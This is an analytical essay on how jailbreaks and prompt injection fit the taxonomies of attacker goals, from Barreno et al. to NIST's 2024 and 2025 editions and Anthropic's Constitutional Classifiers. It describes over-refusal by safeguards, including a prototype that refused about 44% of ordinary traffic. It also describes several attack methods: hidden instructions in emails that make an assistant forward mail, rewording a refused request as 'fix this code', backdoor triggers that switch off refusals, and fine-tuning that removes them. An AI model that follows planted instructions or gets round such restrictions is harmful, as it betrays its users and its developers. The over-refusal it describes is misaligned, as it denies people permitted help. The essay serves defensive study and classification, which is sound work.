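# Eliciting forbidden content from AI models as an attacker goal beyond integrity, availability and privacy

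## The three classic attacker goals and what a jailbreaker wants instead

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Researchers classify these attacks partly by the attacker's goal, and three goals have become standard. An attacker may try to get something harmful past the system (an integrity violation), make the system useless to the people who depend on it (an availability violation), or extract confidential information from it (a privacy violation). General computer security has much the same triad, but uses the term "confidentiality" where machine-learning researchers often say "privacy".

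The triad developed around spam filters and intrusion detectors, programs that only accept or reject inputs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text on request. Their providers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for weapons instructions or for abuse aimed at a particular person, and some users try to get round the refusals. These users want the forbidden text itself, which none of the three goals describes well. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), now lists obtaining such text as a separate goal, while other writers have broadened integrity to include it. Both approaches are easier to judge against the original definitions, which were narrower than the words "integrity" and "availability" suggest.

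### Spam filters and their two kinds of error

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) at the University of California, Berkeley, drew up the first version of the scheme in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* Their running example was an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic and labels each event as normal or as an intrusion, but they also discussed spam filters. They distinguished an "attack", which targets the learning system, from an "intrusion", which targets the computer that system guards. Many researchers had used the two words interchangeably. Someone who fools the detector to break into a server commits both.

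*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) is a fuller account by four of the same five people, and it takes most of its examples from a spam filter. The filter, written f, labels each incoming message x as either 1 for malicious or 0 for benign. Each message also has a true label, y, which Barreno and colleagues assume the defender can find out somehow, such as by sorting a sample by hand. A false positive is a harmless message labelled 1, and a false negative is a harmful message labelled 0. SpamBayes, the real filter they attacked in their own experiments, has a third label, "unsure". But they found that extending the analysis of errors beyond two classes was "not straightforward", and they left that case, along with classifiers that output a number, to future work.

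In the 2010 paper, security means protecting assets from attackers, and a security goal is a requirement whose violation partly or wholly compromises an asset. The paper doesn't define "asset", but its examples make the meaning clear enough. A virus author wants the virus to get through the filter and take control of the machine behind it, and that machine is the asset. The paper derives two goals for a classifier. The integrity goal is to prevent attackers from reaching system assets, and the availability goal is to prevent them from interfering with normal operation. An integrity attack therefore compromises assets through false negatives, and an availability attack causes a denial of service, "usually via false positives". The paper's example of an availability attacker is an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security system to mistake a competitor's customers for intruders and turn them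 away.

One of the paper's examples explains the word "usually". A spammer sends a large campaign with the victim's address in the "From" line, and the victim's inbox fills with bounce notices, out-of-office replies and angry demands to stop. None of these messages is spam, so a filter that lets them all in has labelled every one correctly, but the inbox is still unusable. Availability can therefore fail without any misclassification, while an integrity failure, as the paper defines it, always involves one.

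Their experiments also show that the category describes how a system fails but not the attacker's motive. In a "dictionary attack", the attacker sends the victim emails full of ordinary words, and a filter later trained on those emails learns to treat the words as signs of spam. When such emails made up 1% of a training inbox of about 1,000 messages, a filter trained on the theoretically strongest version of the attack recognised only 4.6% of legitimate mail as legitimate, compared with 97% for a filter trained on a clean inbox of the same size. With a version that used a standard English dictionary, the figure was 66%. This is an availability attack, but its purpose may be to get the spammer's advertisements seen, because a user whose filter blocks so much legitimate mail will probably switch it off.

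The scheme has two further axes. One separates attackers who tamper with the training data ("causative" attacks) from those who only probe the finished system ("exploratory" attacks). The other runs from attacks on one chosen item to attacks on any item. Both axes apply easily to chatbots, but the axis of goals does not. Someone who types cunning requests into a finished chatbot is making an exploratory attack, and may want one particular answer or be content with anything forbidden.

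### Privacy joins the list

Barreno and colleagues left privacy out of the first version in 2006, but they remarked that year that an adversary who knows a classifier's decision boundary might be able to infer confidential facts about the training data. In 2010 they listed extracting personal information from a trained system as a promising subject for research, since the way a spam filter treats certain keywords could reveal what its owner's mail is about or who sends it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues wrote that the 2006 taxonomy had not captured privacy violations, added them as a third kind, and called them "qualitatively different" from the other two. In a privacy violation, the adversary obtains information from the learner that compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users.

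The difference in kind shows up in the mathematics. For privacy Huang and colleagues turned to differential privacy, a guarantee that the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork had formulated. Take a procedure M that publishes something computed from a database, for example an average or a trained classifier. Take any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in a single row, and any possible output t. The procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy if

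log [ Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t) ] ≤ ε.

When ε is small, every output is almost equally likely under either database, so someone who sees the output learns almost nothing about the row in which the two differ. The formula doesn't involve true labels, false positives or false negatives. A spam filter could sort every message correctly and still leak its owner's correspondence. No pattern of classification errors could express this goal, and researchers added privacy to the list because they knew of a class of attacks that the existing goals didn't cover.

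The 2011 paper also changed the meaning of availability. It defines an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes "effectively unusable". This definition covers more kinds of error than the 2010 one but requires a more severe result. It is nearly word for word what the Berkeley group wrote in 2006, when they called availability the broader class of attack. But a few lines later, Huang and colleagues again describe availability as a denial of service in which the filter wrongly rejects harmless input. The boundaries of the triad moved from paper to paper even while the papers were all still about filters.

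### Who gains and who loses

The 2010 paper treats attack and defence as a game in which the defender picks a learning procedure and the attacker picks what to send. Each side has its own cost function C(x, f(x), y), where x is the message, f(x) is the label the filter gave it and y is the label it should have had. Each side's score is the sum of these costs over all the messages. For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues assumed that every cost to the defender corresponds to a similar benefit to the attacker, and vice versa. They added that this assumption is "not essential to our arguments", which extend to arbitrary cost functions.

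They were right to add it, because spam itself badly violates the assumption. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the $200 million in gross revenue that spammers and the merchants who advertise through them take in worldwide. A jailbreaker who gets a moment's amusement from a text that does someone lasting damage also gains far less than the victim loses. This imbalance cannot be what sets jailbreaks apart, since spam, the scheme's original example, has it too.

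Even without that assumption, the game has only two players, and a loss counts only if it falls on one of them. This matters little for spam, because the firms and consumers harmed by spam are mostly the people the filters protect, and the defender acts on their behalf.

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

A prompt is the text that someone gives a language model. In a jailbreak, the model's own user writes a prompt meant to get around restrictions on what the model may output. NIST classes this as a "direct prompting attack" because the attacker is the system's primary user.

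In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for*, observing that discussion until then had assumed a user who attacks a model directly. When a model reads web pages, emails or documents as part of its work, an outsider can hide instructions in them, and the model may follow those instructions while serving the user. This can happen because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, a hidden line in an email might lead a mail assistant to forward private messages to the attacker.

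People often confuse the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking". The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained of seeing the first used where the writer meant the second. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's proposed definitions, which distinguish the two by how the attack works. Prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text, while jailbreaking subverts the safety filters built into the model itself. Under these definitions, a user can do either. The source of the text is more useful for classifying attackers' goals, because it largely determines who is attacking whom. A jailbreak comes from the user, while an indirect prompt injection comes from a third party.

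Indirect prompt injection fits the triad well. NIST classifies it under availability, integrity and privacy, and notes that the person harmed is often the primary user. In the example of the forwarded mail, the mailbox is the asset, its owner bears the loss, and the attacker is an outsider with no right to read it. The triad therefore covers attacks that manipulate language models through ordinary prose, so the problem with jailbreaks must have another source.

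### The spammer and the chatbot user

When a filter keeps blocking a spammer's advertisement, the spammer disguises the wording until it gets through. In the 2010 taxonomy this is the standard exploratory integrity attack, "the shifty spammer". Another person, with an ordinary chatbot account, asks for a page of vicious insults about a former colleague and, when the chatbot refuses, rephrases the request until the chatbot complies.

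The spammer wants an asset behind the filter, the recipient's inbox, and through it the recipient's attention and perhaps money. It is much harder to say what asset the chatbot user has reached. The user has a page of text, but not the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), another customer's conversations, or a foothold on the company's servers. The model will serve the next customer just as it did before. A developer who finds the page in the logs will still count it as a failure of the safeguard, meaning the training and filters that should have stopped the model from writing it, even if nobody else ever sees it and the company's reputation is unharmed. So the asset cannot just be the developer's reputation, though that does suffer when such pages reach the newspapers.

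The two cases also differ in who is harmed. The spammer's victim is the recipient, the person the filter serves. If the chatbot user sends the insults, the victim is the former colleague, who has no account with the chatbot company and may never learn that a chatbot was involved. The chatbot's safeguard therefore protects an outsider from the chatbot's own user, the reverse of what the spam filter does. If the user reads the page once and deletes it, it is hard to name anyone who was harmed, though the jailbreak succeeded as fully as if the insults had been sent.

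The spammer has caused a false negative, because the filter output 0 for a message whose true label is 1. The same error may have occurred in the chatbot. Developers often place a separate classifier in front of a model to sort requests into permitted and forbidden, and if the reworded request passed such a classifier, the classifier committed a false negative in the full 2010 sense. This is where the two cases are most alike. But the model behind the classifier writes replies rather than assigning labels, and a reply can be a refusal, a mild tease, a parody or the full page of venom. To call a reply a false negative, someone must first divide all possible replies into two classes, which is the extension that Barreno and colleagues set aside.

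The harm also doesn't have to be present in the input, as it is with spam. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that draws on the BBC, describes a ChatGPT prompt found by the British security company Mindgard. The company's founder, Peter Garraghan, called the prompt entirely innocent, yet ChatGPT responded with violent and sexualised images that it had not directly requested. If Garraghan's description is right, a filter that labelled the prompt harmless would have been correct about its wording, because the harmful content didn't exist until the defender's own model generated it.

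The spammer and the chatbot user differ most in what they have permission to do. Anyone can send an email to an address, but nobody has invited the spammer to use the recipient's inbox, and the intruder in the 2006 example has even less claim to the server. The chatbot user has an account with a service that exists to answer their requests, but lacks permission for this particular use. InternetUA reports that OpenAI's rules prohibit certain kinds of content and any attempt to get around the restrictions. The remedies therefore differ too. Among the responses to attacks by a model's own users, NIST mentions banning those whose intentions appear malicious, which takes away access they legitimately had.

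### Where the fit fails

In the 2010 wording, an integrity attack compromises assets via false negatives. A jailbreak can cause a false negative, at least where a classifier guards the model, but it doesn't compromise an asset, because the defender has none behind the classifier for the attacker to reach. Likewise, in the 2006 vocabulary, the jailbreaker attacks the learning system but no intrusion follows.

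Jailbreaking doesn't fit under availability either. As the flooded inbox showed, availability can fail without a misclassification, but someone still has to lose the use of something. A jailbreaker leaves the chatbot running for everyone and, if anything, makes it more compliant for themselves.

Privacy comes closer in some cases. A user who jailbreaks a model to recover a stranger's telephone number from its training data has committed a privacy violation, which the triad covers. Weapons instructions also come from what the model has learned, but the violation that Huang and colleagues defined concerns confidential information and the privacy of the system's users. Instructions that a model has pieced together from published textbooks may be very dangerous without having been anyone's secret. The page of insults reveals nothing, since it did not exist until the user asked for it.

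The cost function is more flexible than the definitions. It allows arbitrary costs, so a chatbot company can assign a high cost to abusive text. The function still has no separate term for the former colleague's suffering, which counts only as far as the company chooses to include it or a court or regulator requires it to. The operator of a spam filter seldom faces that decision, because the people who suffer from its errors are its own users and will complain.

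The game also needs the true label, y, to record any error. With spam, the recipient can usually decide the label, but with a jailbreak there may be nobody whose word is final. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its model Claude Fable 5, and the company responded by disabling the model for all customers. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the government believed it had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic had shown the government's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert. By her account, the testers had given Fable 5 code with known or planted flaws. The model refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and the testers then turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts that test the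 patches. Moussouris held that this did not bypass a safeguard and was work that defenders ask of such a model every day. Only Anthropic's and Moussouris's accounts of the government's position are available here, so its reasons may have been better than they sound. The parties could agree on what the testers had typed and what the model had done, and still disagree about whether y was 1 or 0.

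## How NIST added abuse in 2024 and redefined it as misuse in 2025

NIST published its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, as a public draft in March 2023, a first edition in January 2024 (numbered "e2023" despite the later date) and a second edition in March 2025. The draft had three attacker goals. The first edition added a fourth, abuse, which the second edition replaced with misuse enablement. NIST defined abuse mainly by the harm that an attacker does with a model, but it defines misuse enablement by the restriction that an attacker bypasses, so some attacks fall under only one of the two.

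### Chatbots in the 2023 draft

Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST wrote the March 2023 draft, about three months after the release of ChatGPT. They sorted attackers' objectives into availability, integrity and privacy, and their diagram of the field shows these as three separate circles. Language models appear in the draft mainly as a privacy risk, because they can memorise personal details from their training text and repeat them.

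Oprea and Vassilev discuss chatbots for about half a page near the end, under the heading "Beyond Models and Data". They describe prompt injection as an effective new way to trigger bad behaviour, and imagine an attacker who changes the subject of a conversation without the user's knowledge so that the chatbot gives the user misleading or harmful advice. They write that the potential harms here "go beyond the traditional harms considered by AML" (adversarial machine learning). This is the earliest hint in NIST's text that three goals might be too few. But Oprea and Vassilev didn't propose a fourth, and their example is not a jailbreak, because the user is the victim rather than the attacker.

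The draft's glossary describes something closer to a jailbreak, defining prompt injections as malicious instructions that cause a system to generate text "on a topic prohibited by the designers of the system". The draft therefore already contained both the idea of harm from a chatbot's output and the separate idea of breaking a designer's prohibition. NIST based the 2024 category mostly on harm and the 2025 category on breaking prohibitions.

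### Abuse in the January 2024 edition

Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of the company Robust Intelligence joined Oprea and Vassilev for the January 2024 edition. The four divided the taxonomy into predictive AI, which includes classifiers such as spam filters, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other media. They kept the three attacker goals for predictive AI and added a fourth, abuse, which they called specific to generative AI.

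NIST defines an abuse violation as one in which an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". Its examples are promoting hate speech or discrimination, generating media that incite violence against particular groups, and producing images, text or code for a cyberattack.

Without the examples, the general definition does little to distinguish abuse from other uses of a system. Someone who gets a company's chatbot to reveal trade secrets is also turning the system to their own objectives, yet NIST classifies that as a privacy attack. And a person who asks a general writing assistant for a racist leaflet is using it for its intended purpose, writing. The category is mostly defined by its examples, which are all harms to people outside the conversation. These harms don't depend on bypassing a safeguard, so getting the leaflet from a model with no restrictions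 would still be abuse.

NIST brings in safeguards later, in the section on direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the user. It gives such attackers two goals, abuse and invading privacy. Attackers whose goal is abuse bypass safeguards to create misinformation, propaganda, hurtful content, sexual content, malware or phishing messages, and a direct prompt injection with this purpose is a jailbreak. This list is longer than the one in the general definition, and less uniform because sexual content need not hurt anyone. The glossary has no entry for abuse, and it defines a jailbreak without mentioning purpose, as an attack that circumvents "the safety and moderation features placed on LLMs by their creators".

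NIST also uses the word "abuse" in its section on indirect prompt injection, where it divides abuse into fraud, malware and manipulation. Many of the examples come from Greshake and colleagues. A chatbot may recommend a fraudulent website as trustworthy, or an email assistant may pass a malicious prompt on to other people's assistants. In one demonstration, researchers got Microsoft's Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user in these cases is usually the person deceived.

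This section also overlaps with integrity. NIST lists adversarially chosen or arbitrarily wrong summaries of documents, emails and search results as an integrity violation, and a page later lists them again as abuse. It also lists disinformation from search chatbots under both. One technique can serve several goals, but here the same result has two labels, and NIST gives no rule for choosing between them. If the false output were the integrity violation and the attacker's use of it were the abuse, nearly all integrity attacks would also involve abuse, because attackers almost always have some use for the false output.

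### The press release and the slides

NIST's press release of 4 January 2024 gave readers no reason to connect the new abuse category with jailbreaks. It listed evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse as the four major types of attack. Evasion (disguising an input) and poisoning (corrupting the training data) are methods, while the report itself treats privacy and abuse as goals. The list omits the report's goals of availability and integrity. The release described abuse attacks as inserting incorrect information into a source, such as a web page, that an AI then absorbs. It said they differ from poisoning because the false information comes from "a legitimate but compromised source".

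NIST's 2024 definition of abuse attacks involves planting false information in a source, so it doesn't cover jailbreaking, where the attacker plants nothing. It also misses the most dangerous cases, because someone who wants weapons instructions needs them to be correct. In the same release, NIST mentions that chatbots might respond with abusive or racist language after malicious prompts circumvent their guardrails. But it gives this as an example of what untrustworthy data can do, several paragraphs before the four types of attack, and never links it to abuse attacks.

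The report's lead author described the category in a similar way, so the press release's description may be more than a careless simplification. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2024), his slides for a talk that March, puts every example of abuse under the heading of attacks "based on indirect prompt injection". The examples include phishing, fake requests from service providers, spreading malware and denying that Einstein won a Nobel Prize. They also include deepfakes that impersonate people, which can be made without hiding instructions in a web page.

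Vassilev also offered a general account of abuse, which the report lacks. He described abuse violations on one slide as generally "not model features but harms that manifest themselves in the context of model use", and added on the mitigations slide that countering them effectively will take major changes in how society governs social media. This is the plainest form of the consequence-based view, and it is largely sensible, since propaganda does its damage when people read and share it. But it fits awkwardly into a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, which must still classify what the attacker did to the model, even if the harm happens after the text has left it.

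### Misuse enablement in the March 2025 edition

The March 2025 edition calls the attacker's fourth goal misuse enablement and defines it as deliberately getting round "technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner", such as restrictions meant to prevent outputs that could harm others. In the introduction, NIST observes that developers have increasingly used technical measures to reduce harmful uses of their models, and that these measures have become a target for attack. The definition no longer mentions hate speech, incitement or cyberattacks.

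NIST uses "technical restrictions" to mean defences applied to the system, and it names two. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, which teaches it what to refuse, among other things.

NIST justifies the wording on the grounds that, although developers forbid different things, the methods for getting round the prohibitions are often the same across models and kinds of misuse. Adversarial machine learning can therefore classify the methods "without specificity as to the particular kinds of misuse" that a developer wants to prevent. For instance, a prompt that gets a model to adopt a lawless persona may work equally well for eliciting malware and for eliciting insults. A taxonomy that sorted attacks by end use would have to describe the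 same technique repeatedly.

The new definition also let NIST simplify how it classifies attacks that use hidden instructions. NIST now lists fraudulent recommendations, links to malware and messages that spread from one email assistant to the next under integrity, as ways for an attacker to "weaponize the trust" that users place in a system. It also removed the duplicate entries for wrong summaries. The main discussion of misuse is in the section on attacks by a model's own users, which also covers jailbreaks. The running text therefore distinguishes fairly clearly between outsiders turning a model against its user, which violates integrity, availability or privacy, and users getting around the owner's restrictions, which is usually misuse enablement.

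Two of the six authors were new. Maia Hamin came from the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, and Xander Davies came from the UK AI Security Institute. Both institutes test advanced models. Davies also co-wrote AgentHarm, which the edition lists among its benchmarks for susceptibility to jailbreaks. A definition based on circumvention suits people who test safeguards, because they need to be able to say when one has failed. This does not show that Hamin and Davies proposed it, since the six state that they contributed equally and the idea was already in the 2023 and 2024 glossaries. But the edition does show a wider interest in safety. Its executive summary lists new threats to systems' "security, privacy, and safety", while the 2024 summary listed security and privacy challenges.

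NIST gave the change little publicity. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), an updated version of the previous year's talk, gave the new definition in full and replaced "abuse" with "misuse" in a list of adversaries' goals. However, the slide on what was new in the 2025 edition covered only the index, agents, supply-chain attacks, benchmarks and the main classes of attack on generative AI, and did not mention the renamed goal.

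### Which cases leave and which enter

Apart from the hidden instructions, the largest group of cases that the 2025 definition drops is harmful requests that succeed without circumventing any safeguard. Suppose a swindler asks a chatbot for a polite letter from a bank about a locked account. The model doesn't detect the fraud and writes the letter, which the swindler sends to ten thousand people. This is a good example of abuse under the 2024 definition, since the attacker used the model's ability to write to scale up a fraud, but it isn't misuse enablement under the 2025 definition, because the swindler didn't circumvent anything. The 2025 definition also excludes a user who breaks a written policy that no technical measure enforces, and anyone who gets hate speech from a model whose developer never restricted it.

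The 2025 definition also covers circumventions that do no harm. If an airline's system prompt limits its chatbot to questions about flights, a passenger who persuades it to do a child's homework has enabled misuse. NIST lists system prompts as an example of a technical restriction, and it gives preventing harm to others as only one example of a restriction's purpose. The 2024 wording about repurposing, read alone, could also have covered this case, but none of the examples listed with it resemble homework.

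The insults about a former colleague from the previous section are harder to classify. Suppose the user reads them once and deletes them. The user hasn't promoted hate speech, which the general definition of 2024 mentions, but has created hurtful content, which the section on direct prompt injection mentions. Under the 2025 definition, the attack succeeds when the chatbot complies, whatever the user does with the insults afterwards. This makes testing easier, because testers nearly always throw the output away. They can count circumventions, but would have to estimate the harm an attacker might have done with the output.

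The 2025 edition is less clear about whether misuse must be intentional. In the main text the attacker acts deliberately, but the glossary defines misuse enablement as "a circumvention of technical restrictions" and doesn't mention intent. An ordinary user who happened to type Mindgard's apparently innocent prompt and got violent images back would fall outside the main text's definition but arguably within the glossary's.

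The word "owner" is harder to apply when a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can train the model further until it no longer refuses anything. NIST calls this "fine-tuning circumvention" and treats it as an attack. But the person doing it is running their own copy on their own computer, and it isn't obvious that the original developer still owns that system in the sense the definition needs. If the owner is whoever operates the copy, the owner removed the restrictions, so there was no circumvention. NIST presumably means the developer who imposed the restrictions. Its section on attacks by users refers to "a model developer or deployer", which is clearer for hosted services but still doesn't settle who counts as the owner once the weights are public.

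A more basic objection to relying on the owner is that the 2025 definition includes no test of whether a restriction is worth having. If a company instructs its chatbot never to mention the company's safety record, a customer who gets round the instruction has committed the same kind of violation as one who extracts a recipe for nerve gas. A company that removes all its restrictions can no longer suffer misuse enablement, however much harm people do with its model, so a regulator who used the category to measure danger would rate the least careful developers as the safest.

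NIST could fairly reply that the category was never meant to measure danger. It leaves decisions about how much risk to accept outside the taxonomy and refers readers to separate draft guidance on managing misuse. This defence is reasonable, since classifying attacks by method can be useful even if it doesn't record the harm they cause. But the other three categories describe more than a method. Availability, integrity and privacy are properties that a system can lose, whereas circumvention is something an attacker does, often on the way to another goal. A single act with a single purpose can therefore fall into two categories of goal. For example, a user who gets past a refusal in order to extract a stranger's telephone number from the training data has both circumvented a restriction and committed a privacy violation.

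The name "misuse enablement" partly acknowledges this, since it separates the circumvention from the misuse it makes possible. A few jailbreakers defeat refusals for sport, but most want the text, and some want to do something with it. The 2025 definition covers only the circumvention, whereas the 2024 definition focused on how attackers use the output. The change also leaves open how misuse enablement differs from an integrity violation, which NIST now defines as forcing a system to "misperform against its intended objectives".

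The 2025 definition would have narrowed the dispute over Claude Fable 5 but might not have settled it. The 2024 wording would have required the parties to decide whether scripts for testing software patches amount to help with a cyberattack, while the 2025 wording would have required them to decide whether Anthropic had restricted the model from producing such work and whether the testers got round the restriction. These questions are narrower, and the developer is well placed to answer them, but they are close to what the parties disagreed about, which was whether the testers had bypassed a safeguard at all. When a safeguard is a trained tendency to refuse, its exact boundary may not be written down, and people can disagree about whether a reworded request crossed it.

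### Loose ends in the 2025 text

The main text and glossary of the 2025 edition use "misuse enablement", but the new index of attacks uses "misuse violations". The index name suggests that the misuse itself is the violation, a view that NIST dropped in the new definition. The report's list of keywords still includes "abuse". Where the text first introduces the fourth goal, it refers readers to the section on predictive AI for details, but that section lists only three goals.

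The edition is also inconsistent about which attacks serve the goal. Its diagram of attacks on generative AI shows several methods around the misuse circle, but most of them are missing from the corresponding part of the index.

| Attack | In the diagram | In the index | In the running text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting by the user, including jailbreaks | Under misuse | Under misuse, as "prompt injection" | Enabling misuse is one of three goals |
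| Indirect prompt injection | Under misuse | Under availability, integrity and privacy only | "At least three" goals, with misuse not named |
| Data poisoning | Under misuse | Under availability and integrity only | Can plant a hidden trigger in a model |
| Backdoor poisoning | Under misuse | Under integrity and privacy only | The trigger can work as a universal jailbreak |
| Fine-tuning that removes refusals | Under misuse | No entry | An attack by someone who can alter the model |

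The diagram fits the definition better than the index does. If misuse enablement means getting around an owner's restrictions, then retraining a model to remove its refusals does this more thoroughly than prompting can. Poisoning belongs there for the same reason when an attacker corrupts the training data so that a secret phrase later switches the refusals off. Indirect prompt injection is harder to classify. A hidden instruction can make a model produce something its developer prohibited, and the words "at least" leave room for that. But NIST's glossary defines every jailbreak as a direct attack by the user, while its section on indirect injection lists jailbreaking as a technique available to outsiders.

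The index's only entry under misuse, prompt injection, is also slightly off. The glossary defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as an application's designer. A user who jailbreaks a model that has no designer's instructions isn't doing this. The entry's number does lead to the section on direct prompting attacks in general, so a reader who follows it will still find the right material.

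These faults matter because NIST wants other people to build on the index. The index gives each attack an identifier, with NISTAML.04 for misuse violations and NISTAML.018 for prompt injection, so that people can refer to attacks precisely. Vassilev told a forum in spring 2025 that it would help industry build products for checking compliance. A product that followed the index literally would classify jailbreaks as misuse and would have no category for a model whose refusals someone had removed through training.

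NIST has not yet fixed this in a new edition. In 2024 Vassilev announced that the report would be updated annually, with a new draft due in the middle of that year, but the 2025 slides list no edition between "e2023" and "e2025" and label the next one only "e202X". When NIST (2025) announced the second edition that March, it again planned yearly updates. In early December 2026, NIST's web page for the report still presented the March 2025 edition and mentioned no later edition or new draft. The page listed a corrected file from April 2025, which updated the authors' affiliations and the descriptions of the figures, and an error found that June on the first page of the index, while the entry for misuse is on the second page.

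## The view that a jailbreak is an integrity attack on the developer's intended behaviour

The simplest response to the faults in NIST's fourth goal is to drop it and count jailbreaks as integrity violations. A developer intends a model to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreaker makes it comply. If integrity means that a system behaves as its owner intends even when someone tries to subvert it, then a jailbreak violates integrity, and the three goals of integrity, availability and privacy are enough.

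This argument has two versions. In the classifier version, the safeguard sorts requests and replies into permitted and forbidden, like a spam filter, and a jailbreak is a false negative in the 2010 sense. In the specification version, the developer has decided how the whole model should behave, and anyone who forces it to behave differently violates its integrity. The classifier version is more exact and has guided useful engineering, but the specification version covers more jailbreaks. Its drawback is that it defines integrity so broadly that the term could include the other attacker goals.

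### How integrity widened

Barreno and colleagues tied integrity attacks to false negatives. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) defined integrity attacks more broadly, as those that "induce particular outputs or behaviors of the adversary's choosing". By then researchers were attacking systems that did much more than separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. In one of the survey's examples, an attacker makes a car's vision system misread a traffic sign, and the car accelerates. The attacker controls what the car does, even though nothing harmful has slipped past a filter.

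They also count false positives in face recognition as an integrity problem, whereas Barreno and colleagues linked false positives to availability in 2010. This is only a difference in labels, because a positive in face recognition is a match, so a false positive lets an impostor in, just as a spam filter's false negative lets spam in. The substantive change from the 2010 scheme is that integrity is defined by the model's behaviour rather than its errors.

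The 2016 definition relies heavily on the word "adversary" to separate attacks from ordinary use, because every chatbot user, even someone asking for a sonnet about a cat, is trying to get an output of their own choosing. The definition therefore needs to account for what the system's owner wanted, as NIST's 2025 wording does. Under that wording, the attacker must make the system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker. A jailbreak seems to meet both conditions, since the developer intended the model to refuse and the attacker got the requested text.

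NIST does not draw this conclusion, and lists enabling misuse and violating integrity as separate possible goals of a model's own user. The integrity entry concerns agents, which are models that act through software tools. For example, a user might manipulate an agent's tools and run commands on the database behind it. That database is an asset in the 2010 sense, so NIST's example of integrity is much narrower than its definition.

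One could defend NIST by reading "objectives" as the tasks a system is for and "restrictions" as limits on its use. On this reading, a chatbot that produces a well-written abusive letter has performed its task and broken a limit. But developers train models to refuse as well as to help, so it is hard to see why only helping should count as an intended objective. NIST itself describes one family of jailbreaks as exploiting the tension between a model's capabilities and its safety goals.

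### The safeguard as a classifier

In the classifier version of this view, the labels of the 2010 scheme are the safeguard's decisions rather than the model's replies. The safeguard either allows or blocks each exchange, whatever the model writes. A jailbreak is a forbidden exchange that it allows, and an over-refusal is a harmless one that it blocks.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) state this view directly in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* and describe jailbreaks as attacks that exploit safeguards' false negatives. They count trained refusals as safeguards, alongside separate filters, by treating an apology from the model as equivalent to the label "unsafe". Over-refusal also fits this scheme, as a false positive. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes models that refuse harmless requests for containing a word such as "kill", and notes that most models do this more as they become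 safer against harmful output.

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are forbidden and 999,000 are harmless. If its safeguard misses 5% of the forbidden requests, it lets 50 through and blocks 950. If it also wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless requests, that adds 3,996 blocked requests. The safeguard is right about more than 99.5% of all requests, yet about four in five of those it blocks are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common.

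Suppose that a jailbreak spreads online and half of the forbidden requests succeed. Or suppose that an attacker interferes with one company's use of the chatbot, so that the safeguard blocks 9,700 of its 10,000 harmless requests rather than the usual 40.

| Situation | Forbidden requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50 | 3,996 |
| Integrity attack: half of all forbidden requests succeed | 500 | 3,996 |
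| Availability attack on one company | 50 | 13,656 |

Each attack changes only one of the two columns, which matches how the 2010 taxonomy separates the two goals. These numbers show no effect that requires a fourth goal.

The jailbreak has changed only the requests the classifier receives, not the classifier itself. The 5% miss rate applied to an ordinary mixture of forbidden requests, but an attacker looks for wording that the classifier misses and then reuses it. A miss rate is therefore of little use unless one also knows who is sending the requests and how hard they are trying to get past the classifier.

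An integrity attack can also reduce availability through the developer's response. A safeguard usually scores each exchange and blocks those above a threshold. If the developer responds to a jailbreak by lowering the threshold, the safeguard will catch more forbidden requests but also block more harmless ones. Ordinary users then lose some of the service, although the attacker never interfered with their requests.

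### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a safeguard of this kind that they built at Anthropic. They began with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. They used a language model to generate examples from the list and trained two classifiers on them. One reads the user's request. The other reads the reply as the model produces it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates whether the complete reply would be harmful, and it stops the reply if the score passes a threshold.

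Their main concern was "universal" jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. They offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype to answer ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part, and the researchers estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. No jailbreak they reported produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's public chatbot, equivalent to some 440,000 of the million requests in the example above.

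For the next version, Sharma and colleagues chose the threshold settings that caught the most jailbreak attempts while keeping false alarms under fixed limits, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of longer conversations. In automated tests, this version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

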